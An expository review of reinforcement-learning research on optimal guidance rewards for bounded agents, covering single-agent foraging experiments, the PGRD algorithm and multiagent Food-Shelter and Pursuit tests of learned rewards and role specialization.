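# Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams: The Work of Satinder Singh and Colleagues

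## Why a designer might give agents a reward other than the one it cares about

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called an agent chooses actions to maximize a numerical reward. A designer who builds a team of agents usually gives every member the same reward, the score by which the designer will judge the team. In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams* (2012), Liu, Singh and colleagues argued that designers should sometimes use other rewards, at least when the agents have limited planning power. On two small grid worlds, pairs of agents that each learned their own reward earned a higher team score than pairs that planned with the team score directly, even after the researchers counted the computing time spent on learning.

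Satinder Singh, a computer scientist, and Richard Lewis, a psychologist, worked at the University of Michigan. Bingyao Liu and Shiyin Qin worked at Beihang University in Beijing, and Liu was a visiting scholar at Michigan from 2012 to 2013. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) is a longer journal version of the 2012 conference paper, with the same problem, kind of agent and two grid worlds. It adds a variant of one world with an extra "Stay" action. It also tests whether the method still helps when an agent predicts its teammate badly, using seven ways of predicting. Both papers build on earlier work at Michigan with single agents, and most of the reasoning about why a second reward could help comes from that work.

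### Evaluating behaviour and guiding it

In this literature, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation from its environment and picks an action. Its history is everything it has observed and done so far, and its policy is its rule for picking actions. A reward function assigns a number to each history, so the agent receives a reward at every time step. The agent can raise its total reward by planning, which means computing the consequences of actions before taking them, or by learning, which means adjusting its behaviour based on experience.

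Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis that Singh and Lewis supervised, gives the example of a chess program whose designer wants it to win. Rewarding wins and penalizing losses matches that goal exactly, but it provides feedback only once per game, which gives the program little to use for planning or learning. Adding a reward for taking the opponent's queen might produce more wins, even though the designer does not value taking queens for its own sake.

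Designers ordinarily use the same reward function to evaluate behaviour, by ranking some behaviours above others, and to guide the agent, whose planning or learning algorithm uses it to select actions. A designer can instead use a separate function for each purpose. The objective reward expresses what the designer wants, and the guidance reward is what the agent uses to choose actions.

A similar split seems to exist in animals. Singh, Lewis and colleagues framed the idea in evolutionary terms in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Evolutionary success depends on reproduction, but signals about food, pain or novelty guide an animal from moment to moment. For example, hungry rats under some conditions explore an unfamiliar space before they eat. Singh and colleagues replaced reproductive success with a fitness function and searched for the reward function that led a learning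 agent to the highest expected fitness. An engineer can use the same method by replacing fitness with the objective reward.

Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, state the resulting problem compactly. Let $A$ be an agent, $M$ its environment and $A^R$ the same agent when the reward function $R$ guides it. Running $A^R$ in $M$ produces a history $h$, partly by chance. The objective utility of that history is the average objective reward $R^O$ per time step:

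$$U^O(h) = \frac{1}{|h|}\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} R^O(h_t)$$

The optimal rewards problem is to choose, from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the one that gives the highest expected objective utility:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A^R, M \rangle}\left[U^O(h)\right]$$

Under this formula, the designer tries each candidate as the agent's guidance reward, scores the resulting behaviour by the objective reward, and keeps the best candidate. If the candidates include the objective reward, the exact solution cannot do worse than the usual practice of giving the agent that reward. The best choice also depends on the agent $A$, so an agent that plans further ahead may need a different guidance reward, or none, for the same task and objective.

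In one experiment in Sorg's thesis, the best reward to give an agent sometimes reversed the designer's own ranking of outcomes. The agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm earns 0.04 of objective reward and eating a fish earns 1, but to catch a fish the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg varied the length of the agent's life and searched for the best guidance reward at each length. For lives of roughly 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward made eating worms attractive and punished eating fish, because the agent had time to learn to fish but too little time left to benefit from it. From 26,000 steps the signs flipped, and the best reward punished eating worms so that the agent would carry them to the fish. With the objective reward as guidance, even after Sorg tuned it by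 adding a constant, the agent did not benefit from fishing until lives reached about 40,000 steps.

### Why only bounded agents gain

A guidance reward that differs from the objective reward can help only a bounded agent, one whose computation or knowledge is too limited for it to act optimally. An agent with unlimited computation and knowledge will find the behaviour with the highest expected objective utility if it is given the objective reward. A different guidance reward can at best lead it to behaviour that is equally good.

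A bounded agent can benefit from a different reward when that reward is easier for it to act on and acting on it also serves the objective. This isn't obvious because, as Sorg points out, an agent that is bad at maximising the objective reward will generally be bad at maximising other rewards too.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) gives a small example. A bird forages on a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors separated by walls. A worm sits at the closed end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The objective reward is 1 for eating and 0 otherwise. The bird can see where the worm is, and it plans by considering every sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it must look 8 steps ahead to find a plan that includes eating the worm.

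If the bird can look only 4 steps ahead and the worm is farther away than that, every plan it considers earns zero. Its actions all tie, so it picks among them at random. The objective reward describes exactly what the designer wants, but it doesn't help the bird choose an action here.

Sorg and colleagues tried adding an inverse-recency feature to the reward. Its value is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of time steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. (Later versions count the steps since the agent last visited its present location.) Repeating an action from one step ago scores 0, and repeating one from ten steps ago scores 0.9. With a positive weight on this feature, the 4-step plans no longer tie, because plans that lead into corridors the bird hasn't visited recently score higher. The bird sweeps the grid instead of dithering, and eventually the worm comes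 within 4 steps. The reward for eating then enters the bird's plans and dominates them.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9, then ran the agents for 200,000 steps, averaging over 200 trials. At depth 0 the agent does not plan, so its reward makes no difference. From depth 8 upward, the objective reward already produces optimal behaviour. At depths 1 to 7 the added feature helped a lot, and in some cases an agent with the better reward matched or beat one that planned two steps deeper on the objective reward. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of limits, with the benefit peaking when the agent is moderately bounded. That seems plausible, though their only evidence for the full curve is this one grid.

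An agent can also be limited in what it sees and remembers. In a second experiment, the bird could plan without any depth limit, but it could see the worm only when standing on it, and its model of the world kept no record of where it had already looked. With the objective reward, the bird ate about 0.000009 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.006 eaten by a bird acting at random, because it kept returning to the same spot. The best guidance reward, which put a weight of 0.989 on inverse recency and 0.147 on eating, raised its rate to 0.0745. An agent with a proper memory of where it had searched reached 0.115, so the reward made up for much of the missing memory but not all of it.

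### Paying for the search

In these experiments, Sorg and colleagues found good rewards by simulating agents under many candidate rewards before the measured run began, but they did not count that computing time as the agent's. A sceptic could fairly object that the designer should have used that time for deeper planning.

Bratman and colleagues distinguished weak from strong mitigation of an agent's limitations. Weak mitigation holds when some guidance reward makes a bounded agent do better than the objective reward does, regardless of the computation needed to find that guidance reward. Such a reward can still be worth having if the designer finds it once and then uses it for a long time. Strong mitigation is a harder standard because learning a guidance reward must still improve results when learning and planning share the same limited computation.

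To make that precise they compared two designs. One is a plain planner $A(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for settings such as planning depth that determine how much computation it uses. The other, $CA(\theta)$, has two parts: an actor-agent that plans actions and a critic-agent that learns the guidance reward the actor plans with. The critic-agent itself works from the objective reward. Given a budget $\tau$, say a limit on processor time per decision, strong mitigation holds when

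$$\max_{\theta:\,\mathrm{Res}(CA(\theta)) \le \tau} \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle CA(\theta), M\rangle}[U^O(h)] \;>\; \max_{\theta:\,\mathrm{Res}(A(\theta)) \le \tau} \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(\theta), M\rangle}[U^O(h)]$$

where $\mathrm{Res}$ measures the resources an agent consumes. The left side is the best reward-learning agent the designer can afford and the right side is the best plain planner. Since the critic takes time, the reward learner on the left will typically have to plan less deeply.

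The main test used another foraging grid, 5 × 3. Each corridor ends in a food source that never runs out and gives a reward of 0.01. One corridor also holds a better item that gives a reward of 1. When the agent eats it, it reappears in a different corridor. One move in ten doesn't go where the agent intended. Bratman and colleagues ran planners with depths from 3 to 11, and the depth-11 planner acts optimally here. The critic-agents could add three weighted features to the objective reward: inverse recency, a bonus for actions the agent had rarely taken in a given place, and the distance to the better food. Some critics chose among 125 fixed combinations of weights, while another used PGRD (Policy Gradient for Reward Design), an algorithm that adjusts the weights in the direction that raises objective utility.

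At a fixed planning depth of 5, every reward learner collected more objective reward over 20,000 steps than the plain planner, but that comparison ignores processor time. When the planners had less than about 0.22 milliseconds of processor time per decision, a shallow planner with a learned reward outperformed the deepest plain planner that could run in the time available. With more time, plain planning did better.

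The figure of 0.22 milliseconds comes from one program on one machine, so it matters less than the existence of a crossover. Some of the advantage may come from the distance feature itself rather than from learning rewards. The feature can direct a short-sighted planner towards food beyond its planning depth, and the plain planner didn't have it. The critic still had to learn whether to use the feature and how much weight to give it.

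The result reappeared in other settings. On a larger grid, with an actor-agent that samples possible futures instead of working through all of them, the crossover came at about 8 milliseconds. When the agents also had to learn how that grid worked, the reward learners did better at every setting tested, partly because a reward for exploring sped up that learning. The results were more mixed on a simulated taxi task. A critic that settled on a single reward did badly, and only a critic that switched rewards according to the situation beat plain planning, at budgets below about 4 milliseconds. Even that critic failed when the actor-agent was learning its own model of the task. The authors suspect that the actor's changing behaviour misled the critic, which is discouraging for teams, where every agent has a teammate that is also changing.

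In the board game Othello, the reward learner took nearly twice as long per decision as the plain planner at the largest setting (500 sampled lines of play, up to 25 moves deep). With equal time per decision, it still did better than the plain planner against a fixed opponent, because its learned reward for board positions let it choose good moves from fewer and shallower samples.

### The objective has to be right already

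All of this work assumes that the designer knows the objective reward and has stated it correctly. Liu and colleagues state this assumption for teams at the outset, and Sorg states it for single agents. In Sorg's example of how it fails, a designer rewards a self-driving car for reaching its destination and punishes it for crashing. The car then drives on the shoulder because its reward doesn't penalize that.

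Finding out what people want is a separate problem. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from watching a person act, and preference elicitation builds one from a person's answers to questions. Bratman and colleagues distinguish both from the optimal rewards problem for this reason. Solving the optimal rewards problem would do nothing to stop the self-driving car from driving on the shoulder, because the search would score every candidate guidance reward by the same faulty objective. If driving on the shoulder gets the car there sooner, the selected reward might well make it do so more reliably.

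## Stating the team problem and building agents that learn their own rewards

To move from one agent to a team, Liu and colleagues kept the objective reward as the measure of success and gave each agent a guidance reward of its own. Every agent $A_i$ receives its own observation and picks its own action, and the actions together change the environment $M$. If agent $i$ plans with a reward $R_i$ from a candidate set $\mathcal{R}_i$, the multiagent optimal rewards problem is to find

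$$(R_1^*, \ldots, R_n^*) = \arg\max_{R_1 \in \mathcal{R}_1, \ldots, R_n \in \mathcal{R}_n} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A_1^{R_1}, \ldots, A_n^{R_n}, M \rangle}\left[U^O(h)\right]$$

where $h$ is now the joint history of all the agents. The agents can't communicate, so any coordination has to come out of their separate planning and learning. The definition allows any number of agents, though Liu and colleagues tested only pairs.

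The search runs over whole sets of rewards because the value of one agent's reward depends on what the others do. In Food-Shelter, one of the two grid worlds, food appears at changing places along the top of the grid and earns 1. A shelter at the bottom keeps breaking, and the team loses 1 for every step it stays broken. A reward that makes one agent roam for food works well if the other agent looks after the shelter, and badly if the other agent roams too. If the agents are otherwise identical, swapping their rewards leaves the expected score unchanged, so any best solution with two different rewards is equally good with the rewards swapped. A compromise halfway between these two solutions can be worse than either.

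As with a single agent, the solution also depends on how each agent plans. A designer who gives one agent a deeper planner may have to change both agents' rewards, because the upgrade can change what is most useful for the teammate to do.

### Choosing what the reward can express

Liu and colleagues restricted the search to one number per agent:

$$R_i(h) = R^O(h) + w_i\left(1 - \frac{1}{c_i}\right)$$

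The expression in brackets is the inverse-recency feature from the foraging experiments, where $c_i$ is the number of steps since agent $i$ was last at its present location. The agent learns only the coefficient $w_i$. The table gives the extra term's value for coefficients of +0.05 and −0.05, about the size the agents learned in the experiments.

| Steps since last visit | Feature | Added reward at +0.05 | Added reward at −0.05 |
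|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| 10 | 0.9 | +0.045 | −0.045 |

Suppose two agents each compare staying in place with a three-step walk through squares they last visited ten steps ago, and neither plan reaches food. With the discount of 0.95 per step that Liu and colleagues used, the walk adds about +0.13 for the agent with the positive coefficient and −0.13 for the other. Staying adds nothing for either. Both plans have the same objective reward, so the small extra term determines the choice, and the first agent walks while the other stays.

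Food at the end of the same walk would add 0.90, which outweighs the extra term in both cases, so the agent can still make a trip to food within planning range despite the negative coefficient. The penalty for a broken shelter gives the agent a reason to look after the shelter, and the coefficient only removes its reasons to wander off.

Liu and colleagues chose this feature because it isn't specific to a task, and because seeking or avoiding exploration is a simple way for two agents to differ. It also requires no communication, since each agent needs only its own past locations and the shared objective reward. With a coefficient of zero, an agent's reward is just the objective reward, so the usual practice remains an option. But a single coefficient can only make an agent more or less inclined to move around, so the designer would have to think of other features for a task whose roles differed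 in some other way.

### Planning around a teammate

Each team member combines an actor-agent and a critic-agent, as in the single-agent design of Bratman and colleagues. Every critic-agent receives the same objective reward after the joint action but adjusts only its own actor-agent's reward.

The actor-agent plans with UCT, an algorithm that simulates a fixed number of possible futures, each up to a fixed depth, starting from the current state. Within a simulation it has to decide which actions to try. At each point it picks the action with the highest value of

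$$Q(s,a,d) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s,d)}{n(s,a,d)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a,d)$ is the average guidance reward collected in simulations that took action $a$ in state $s$ at depth $d$, and the $n$ terms count how often the simulations have reached that state and tried that action there. The square root is large for actions with few trials, so UCT runs most of its simulations on promising actions but still tries the others. After the last simulation, the agent uses the averages at the current state as its action values. It acts once, discards the tree and starts again at the next step.

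In these experiments, the agents know exactly how the environment responds to actions, but they don't know what their teammate will do. Each agent therefore records its teammate's past actions and uses them to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues explain in the journal version that the agent at first treats all possible actions as equally likely, then follows the observed frequencies. In the main Food-Shelter experiments, those frequencies depend only on where the teammate is standing. If the teammate has moved north on 15 of its 20 visits to a square, it will move north in about three quarters of the simulations that put it there. The researchers tested seven ways of predicting, which differ in the parts of the state they take into account.

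Each agent needs the same amount of computation to learn the coefficient however many teammates it has, because every critic-agent works separately and in parallel. Planning would take more computation with more teammates, because an agent would have more behaviour to model and more actions to sample in every simulation.

### Learning the coefficient

The critic-agent uses PGRD, an algorithm that Sorg, Singh and Lewis presented in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. It builds on the observation that a planner turns a reward function into behaviour. The reward's coefficients are therefore indirect parameters of the agent's policy, and standard policy gradient methods can adjust them.

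Those methods need a policy that changes smoothly with its settings. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value doesn't have one, because a tiny change in reward either leaves its choice alone or flips it. PGRD uses a soft-max policy instead, which gives action $a$ the probability

$$\mu(a) = \frac{e^{\kappa Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\kappa Q(a')}}$$

The temperature $\kappa$ multiplies the values here, so a higher temperature makes the choice less random, contrary to the usual convention. At the setting of 100, an action whose value is 0.05 higher than another's is about 148 times as likely to be chosen, while actions with equal values remain equally likely.

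The critic-agent then works out how the coefficient affected the choice the agent just made. For a soft-max policy,

$$\frac{\nabla \mu(a)}{\mu(a)} = \kappa\left[\nabla Q(a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a')\,\nabla Q(a')\right]$$

where $\nabla$ is the derivative with respect to $w_i$. The derivative of an action's value, $\nabla Q(a)$, has a simple meaning in this reward space. Since the coefficient multiplies the inverse-recency feature, $\nabla Q(a)$ is the discounted total of that feature over the simulated futures that begin with $a$, averaged across those futures. Actions that lead to places the agent hasn't visited for a while have a high value gradient, and staying put has a low one. UCT can add up this total in the same simulations that estimate the action values.

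A reward often arrives some time after the action that earned it, so PGRD keeps a decaying trace $z$ of these quantities. After each action $a_t$ and the objective reward $r_{t+1}$ that follows, it updates the trace and then the coefficient:

$$z_{t+1} = \beta z_t + \frac{\nabla \mu(a_t)}{\mu(a_t)}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\left(r_{t+1} z_{t+1} - \lambda w_t\right)$$

An agent's $w$ rises if a positive reward arrives soon after the agent chose to explore, and falls if a penalty arrives instead. Both agents start with $w = 0$, so they begin by planning with the objective reward. Liu and colleagues used the same settings throughout, without tuning them.

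| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 0.95 | Weight of each further step in a plan |
| Temperature $\kappa$ | 100 | How strongly the agent favours the best-valued action |
| Learning rate $\alpha$ | 0.0001 | Size of each change to the coefficient |
| Trace decay $\beta$ | 0.9 | How long past actions keep receiving credit |
| Regularization $\lambda$ | 0 | Pull of the coefficient back towards zero |

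*Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver, 2011) describes a trade-off in choosing the trace decay rate $\beta$ for the policy-gradient method that PGRD generalizes. A rate close to 1 gives credit to actions far in the past, which reduces the systematic error in the estimated gradient but adds noise. The variance grows as $1/(1-\beta)^2$, so raising $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.99 would multiply it by 100. According to the companion paper, *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), the estimate is close to the true gradient when $1/(1-\beta)$ exceeds the environment's mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting situation stops mattering. With $\beta = 0.9$, the mixing time must therefore be under ten steps. In Food-Shelter the food is six to eight moves from the shelter, so the decision to set out still gets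 43 to 53 percent of its original credit when the agent reaches the food.

Baxter and colleagues point out that small steps improve the average reward even when the gradient estimate is inexact, as long as it lies within 90 degrees of the true gradient. For a single agent with one coefficient, the estimate only needs to have the right sign.

### The shortcut for UCT

PGRD originally worked with planners that consider every possible future up to a fixed depth. UCT is harder to differentiate because the reward determines not only how much each simulated future is worth but also which futures UCT simulates, since the algorithm favours actions that have scored well so far. Changing the coefficient would therefore change the search tree.

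Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, ignore the reward's effect on the tree. They treat the simulated futures as given and differentiate only the rewards along them. They justify this by arguing that with unlimited simulations, UCT's values converge to those of full planning to the same depth, so how it picked its simulations stops mattering. This argument is slightly awkward because the method is meant to help agents with few simulations. They also state a convergence theorem for a different sampling planner, whose tree doesn't depend on the reward, and call the UCT version approximate.

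In their test, UCT agents with 100 simulations per decision still learned near-optimal behaviour in 5 × 5 mazes at every planning depth tried. Those agents could learn a separate reward for each move between squares, so the result doesn't show that one coefficient would be enough.

### A worked example

The following example is not from the papers. Two agents each choose between moving out and staying. Both actions have equal value, so each action has probability 0.5. Moving out leads to a square last visited ten steps ago and has a value gradient of 0.9. Staying has a value gradient of 0. The average gradient over the two actions is 0.45.

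Agent 1 happens to move, which adds $100 \times (0.9 - 0.45) = 45$ to its trace. Agent 2 stays, which adds $100 \times (0 - 0.45) = -45$. Suppose nothing else enters either trace and the team earns a shared reward of 1 four steps later. By then the traces have shrunk to $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$ of their original size, or about 29.5 and −29.5. Each coefficient changes by its agent's trace times the reward and the learning rate, so agent 1's rises by about 0.003 and agent 2's falls by the same amount.

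These changes are small, but the high temperature magnifies them. If the same choice comes up again, agent 1 moves out with probability 0.57 and agent 2 with probability 0.43. The agents are now slightly more likely to repeat the combination that came before the reward. After about 17 such events, the coefficients would reach the +0.05 and −0.05 in the earlier table.

The update doesn't depend on whether either action caused the reward. If the reward was unrelated to agent 1's action, agent 1 would have been as likely to receive −0.003 as +0.003, and such errors cancel on average over many events. They can still make the coefficients diverge early in a run, and if the agents are identical, which one becomes the explorer may be a matter of chance.

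Liu and colleagues made both agents in the same-reward team use the same learned reward by averaging their gradients and giving both the same update. In the example, the gradients of 29.5 and −29.5 average to zero, so neither coefficient changes. The team can learn to reward both agents more for exploring, or both less, but it can't learn to reward only one of them for exploring.

### When the teammate is learning too

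For each agent, the teammate is a part of the environment that keeps changing, which makes the environment nonstationary. Each agent learns both a reward coefficient and a model of its teammate, so a pair has four learning processes that affect one another. Some of this nonstationarity remains in the objective-reward team, where the rewards are fixed but the agents still learn models of their teammates.

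The teammate models also adapt slowly, because they weight old and new observations equally. Suppose a teammate leaves a certain square on half of its first 1,000 visits and then, after its coefficient falls, on a tenth of the next 1,000. The model's estimate is then 30 percent, three times the current rate. The agent plans with that estimate, and its critic-agent learns from the results.

For a single agent, Sorg and colleagues proved that PGRD converges. Over an unlimited run the coefficients settle, with probability one, on a stable point of the estimated gradient, which is typically a local optimum of objective utility. The proof requires a fixed environment and a fixed planning model. It also requires positive regularization and step sizes $\alpha_t$ that satisfy

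$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$$

so that the steps can cover any distance in total but shrink fast enough for the noise to die out.

The team experiments used no regularization and a constant step size, so the reward in the worked example would still move a coefficient by 0.003 after a million steps. These departures from the guarantee's conditions are probably not serious, because the single-agent experiments made them too, with the reward coefficients capped between −1 and 1, and PGRD still improved the agents' results. A designer who wanted the guarantee could change the settings.

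No setting makes the environment stationary, but an older result suggests that simultaneous learning can still work. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved that when agents share one payoff and each adjusts its own policy by gradient ascent at the same time, they take exactly the same steps as a single learner that controls all the policies. The probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum in which each agent's parameters appear in only one term. Each agent can therefore compute its own step without knowing how the others are changing.

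If the teammate models were fixed, the same argument should apply to a pair of PGRD agents, which would then act like one learner with two coefficients. The remaining difficulty would be that the models change. An agent's behaviour depends on a growing record of its teammate's actions, whereas Peshkin and colleagues assumed a policy with a fixed, finite memory. Liu and colleagues warn in the journal version that the changing models may prevent the rewards from converging or create more poor local optima.

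Poor local optima can occur even when models don't change. Peshkin and colleagues give an example in which one agent chooses between a safe payoff of 5 and a second stage where both agents must pick the same action. The payoff there is 10 if they match and -10 if they don't. If the second agent picks roughly at random, the first does best to take the safe payoff. The agents then never reach the second stage, where it would help for the second agent to commit to one action. Neither agent can improve the result alone, so gradient learners can stay at this poor optimum.

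More recent theory gives guarantees for some teams of independent learners, but not for this one. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that agents without communication can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain much by changing only its own. Their result covers teams with a shared reward, and the required computation does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. However, it is for a different learning algorithm and requires that no agent's actions affect another agent's state. Food-Shelter doesn't meet this requirement, because either agent can change the other's situation by taking the food or repairing the shelter. Even where the theorem applies, the agents could reach an equilibrium as poor as the one with the safe payoff in Peshkin and colleagues'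 example.

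## Testing whether learned rewards pay and whether the agents divide the work

Liu and colleagues tested their agents in two small worlds to find out whether a learned reward raises the team's score, and whether it helps to let each agent learn a different reward. Food-Shelter has two clearly different jobs, while Pursuit needs both agents to do much the same job.

### The two worlds

Food-Shelter is a grid of seven rows and five columns. Walls divide the upper part into five corridors, and a food item lies at the top of one of them. When an agent gathers it, the team gains 1 and new food appears at the top of another corridor, chosen at random. The shelter is in the middle of the bottom row, where both agents start. It breaks with probability 0.3 at each step, and the team then loses 1 per step until an agent standing there repairs it. A run lasts 5,000 steps.

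With these numbers, one agent should ideally stay to repair the shelter while the other goes for food. The shortest trip to the food and back takes 12 steps. If both agents were away that long, the shelter would be broken for about 10 of those steps on average, so the team would lose about 10 to gain 1.

Pursuit takes place on a 5 × 5 grid over 10,000 steps. The two agents start in one corner and the prey starts in the opposite one. At each step the agents move first, and then the prey moves to stay as far from them as it can. The team earns a reward of 1 when the agents trap the prey in any corner, and all three then return to their starting places. One agent can't trap the prey because a corner has two ways out.

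### Comparing teams at equal computing time

Liu and colleagues compared three teams that plan with UCT. In the objective-reward team, both agents plan with the team score. In the individual-reward team, each agent also learns its own coefficient on the inverse-recency feature. In the same-reward team, the two agents learn one shared coefficient. The researchers ran each team at every planning depth from 2 to 8 steps and with 50 to 500 simulated futures per decision, in increments of 50, for a total of 70 settings per team. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

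They plotted each setting as a point, with seconds of processor time per decision on the horizontal axis and objective utility on the vertical axis. To check for strong mitigation, a reader can choose a time limit, say 0.8 seconds, and compare each team's highest point within that limit. If a reward-learning team has the highest point, learning the reward was a better use of the time than more planning.

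In both worlds, both reward-learning teams beat the objective-reward team at every time limit. In Food-Shelter the individual-reward team did best, with the same-reward team slightly behind and the objective-reward team far behind. In Pursuit the same-reward team did best and the individual-reward team came second. Liu and colleagues published these scores as graphs without a table, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences. The error bars are mostly too small to see.

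The tests showed no crossover like the one Bratman and colleagues found for single agents, where plain planning did better once it had enough time. But one may well lie beyond the range tested. From the shelter, an agent needs seven to nine actions to reach the food and gather it, so a plan of eight steps can include a meal in only three of the five corridors. In both worlds, planning further ahead also raised scores much more than simulating more futures did.

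A more serious gap is that the objective-reward team had no exploration bonus. Liu and colleagues chose the inverse-recency feature partly because it had already helped single agents with limited planning. Some of the gain may therefore come from having the feature rather than from learning its weight. They could have tested this with a team whose weights were fixed, say at +0.05 for one agent and −0.05 for the other. Bratman and colleagues did include an agent with the best fixed reward from their candidate set, and at a planning depth of 5 it outperformed all their reward learners.

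A designer wouldn't usually know the best weights in advance, and the method is meant to find them without hand-tuning. But the experiments don't show whether learned weights do better than a reasonable guess. They also don't compare the method with difference rewards, which are based on how much each agent's own actions changed the team's score.

### Why a shared reward won in Pursuit

The individual-reward team could have learned two equal coefficients, so its best available rewards were at least as good as the same-reward team's. It must have lost in Pursuit because it learned less well in the time it had. Liu and colleagues explain that Pursuit doesn't require separate roles, which makes a single shared reward easier to learn. Averaging the two agents' gradients probably also removes some noise, whereas two separate coefficients can become different by chance. In most Pursuit runs the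 individual-reward agents ended up with similar positive coefficients, and they scored worse in the runs where they didn't.

In Food-Shelter, the same-reward team did almost as well as the individual-reward team, so most of the improvement there came from having a learned reward at all. A smaller part came from each agent having its own.

Agents with the same reward can still behave differently. For example, an agent beside a broken shelter has a reason to repair it that an agent at the far end of a corridor doesn't have. Similarly, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, found that neural network agents sharing one policy could take on different roles once they could sense each other.

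Amir and colleagues also offer a more general account of when different roles pay. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One function turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another combines the task scores into the team reward. They define the gain from diversity as

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{het}} - R_{\text{hom}}$$

where $R_{\text{het}}$ is the best reward when agents may divide their effort differently, and $R_{\text{hom}}$ is the best reward when they must all divide it in the same way.

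Suppose a team has two agents and two tasks. Each task's score is the largest effort any one agent puts into it, and the team reward is the lower of the two scores. Identical agents do best by splitting their effort evenly, which gives 0.5. If each agent takes a different task, the team gets 1, so $\Delta R$ is 0.5. Now suppose a task's score is the smallest effort any agent puts into it, so everyone has to contribute. Specialists then can't beat identical agents, so $\Delta R$ is zero.

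Food-Shelter resembles the case where one agent is enough for each task but the team can't neglect either task, and Pursuit resembles the case where every agent has to contribute. The comparison is loose because the theory covers a single choice of effort, while the grid worlds run for thousands of steps. However, Amir and colleagues found that the theory's predictions also held in simulated games of goal capture, tag and football, where agents move around over time.

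### Measuring the division of work

To measure how far the agents divided the work in Food-Shelter, Liu and colleagues calculated what share of each agent's useful actions consisted of gathering food:

$$f_i = \frac{\text{food gathered by agent } i}{\text{food gathered by agent } i + \text{repairs made by agent } i}$$

The specialization ratio is the difference between the two shares, $|f_1 - f_2|$. Suppose one agent gathers food 90 times and makes 10 repairs, while the other gathers food 5 times and makes 95 repairs. Their shares are 0.90 and 0.05, and the ratio is 0.85. A ratio of 0 means both agents had the same mix of jobs, and a ratio of 1 means each did only one job.

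For similar computing time, the individual-reward team generally had a much higher ratio than the objective-reward team. Maps of where the agents spent their time show the same thing. At a planning depth of 3, the agent that did more of the repairs stayed closer to the shelter when it had learned its own reward.

The ratio doesn't measure how much work the agents did. A team that gathered one item of food and made one repair in 5,000 steps could score a perfect 1. Specialization also isn't always efficient, as Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*. They trained pairs of agents to cook soup in simulated kitchens and measured how much the agents' mixes of actions differed. Pairs specialized more when narrow passages or a shortage of pots kept them from working in parallel. But they also specialized more as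 the number of possible situations grew, even where two generalists should in theory have been faster. The researchers suspect specializing is easier to learn. The ratio in Food-Shelter is therefore useful mainly alongside the team's score, which was also higher.

The agents' learned coefficients also differed. In most of 100 runs at depth 8 with 500 simulated futures, one agent ended with a slightly positive coefficient, which suits gathering food, and the other with a coefficient near zero or slightly negative, which suits staying at the shelter. Runs without this split had lower scores. This suggests that the split helped, but it is only a correlation across runs, and a run that went badly for another reason might also have failed to produce a split.

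At the greatest depths, the objective-reward team specialized at least as well as the individual-reward team. Liu and colleagues explain that a learned reward can help only bounded agents, and that at the largest depth the agents "have no planning bounds". The direction of the effect fits the theory, but the agents still have planning bounds. An agent with four moves has 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves, and it simulates at most 500 futures. It also has only a rough idea of what its teammate will do.

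The evidence on coefficients comes from depth 8 with 500 simulations, the most powerful planner tested. Agents without learned rewards already divided the work about as well at that setting, so the split in rewards, though real, can't be what made specialization possible there.

### Adding a move that only one agent needs

In the journal version, Liu and colleagues gave the Food-Shelter agents an extra action, Stay. They expected it to help the agent at the shelter but not the one looking for food. It also makes planning harder for both, because having five actions instead of four roughly triples the number of five-step sequences to consider.

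All the teams they tested lost some of their score, but the individual-reward team lost less. They counted how often the food-gathering agent chose Stay in each team, at two planner settings:

| | Individual-reward team | Objective-reward team |
|---|---|---|
| First planner setting | 185 | 1,113 |
| Second planner setting | 140 | 683 |

The agent chose Stay on 1,113 of 5,000 steps, or 22 percent of the time. An agent that picked among the five actions at random would stay about 1,000 times, so this one may often have been choosing at random among tied actions because the food was too far away to appear in its plans. A positive coefficient breaks such ties in favor of moving.

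The two agents' coefficients also moved further apart when Stay was available. This is the most direct evidence that the learned rewards change how the agents work, because it links a difference in reward to a specific kind of wasted action. It is less clear that the shelter agent gained anything from Stay, because the shelter is on the bottom row and the agent could already stay in place by trying to move off the grid.

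### When agents predict their teammates badly

These agents had a perfect model of the world, which few real systems have. Their predictions of each other were less reliable, and the journal version tests how much the quality of those predictions matters.

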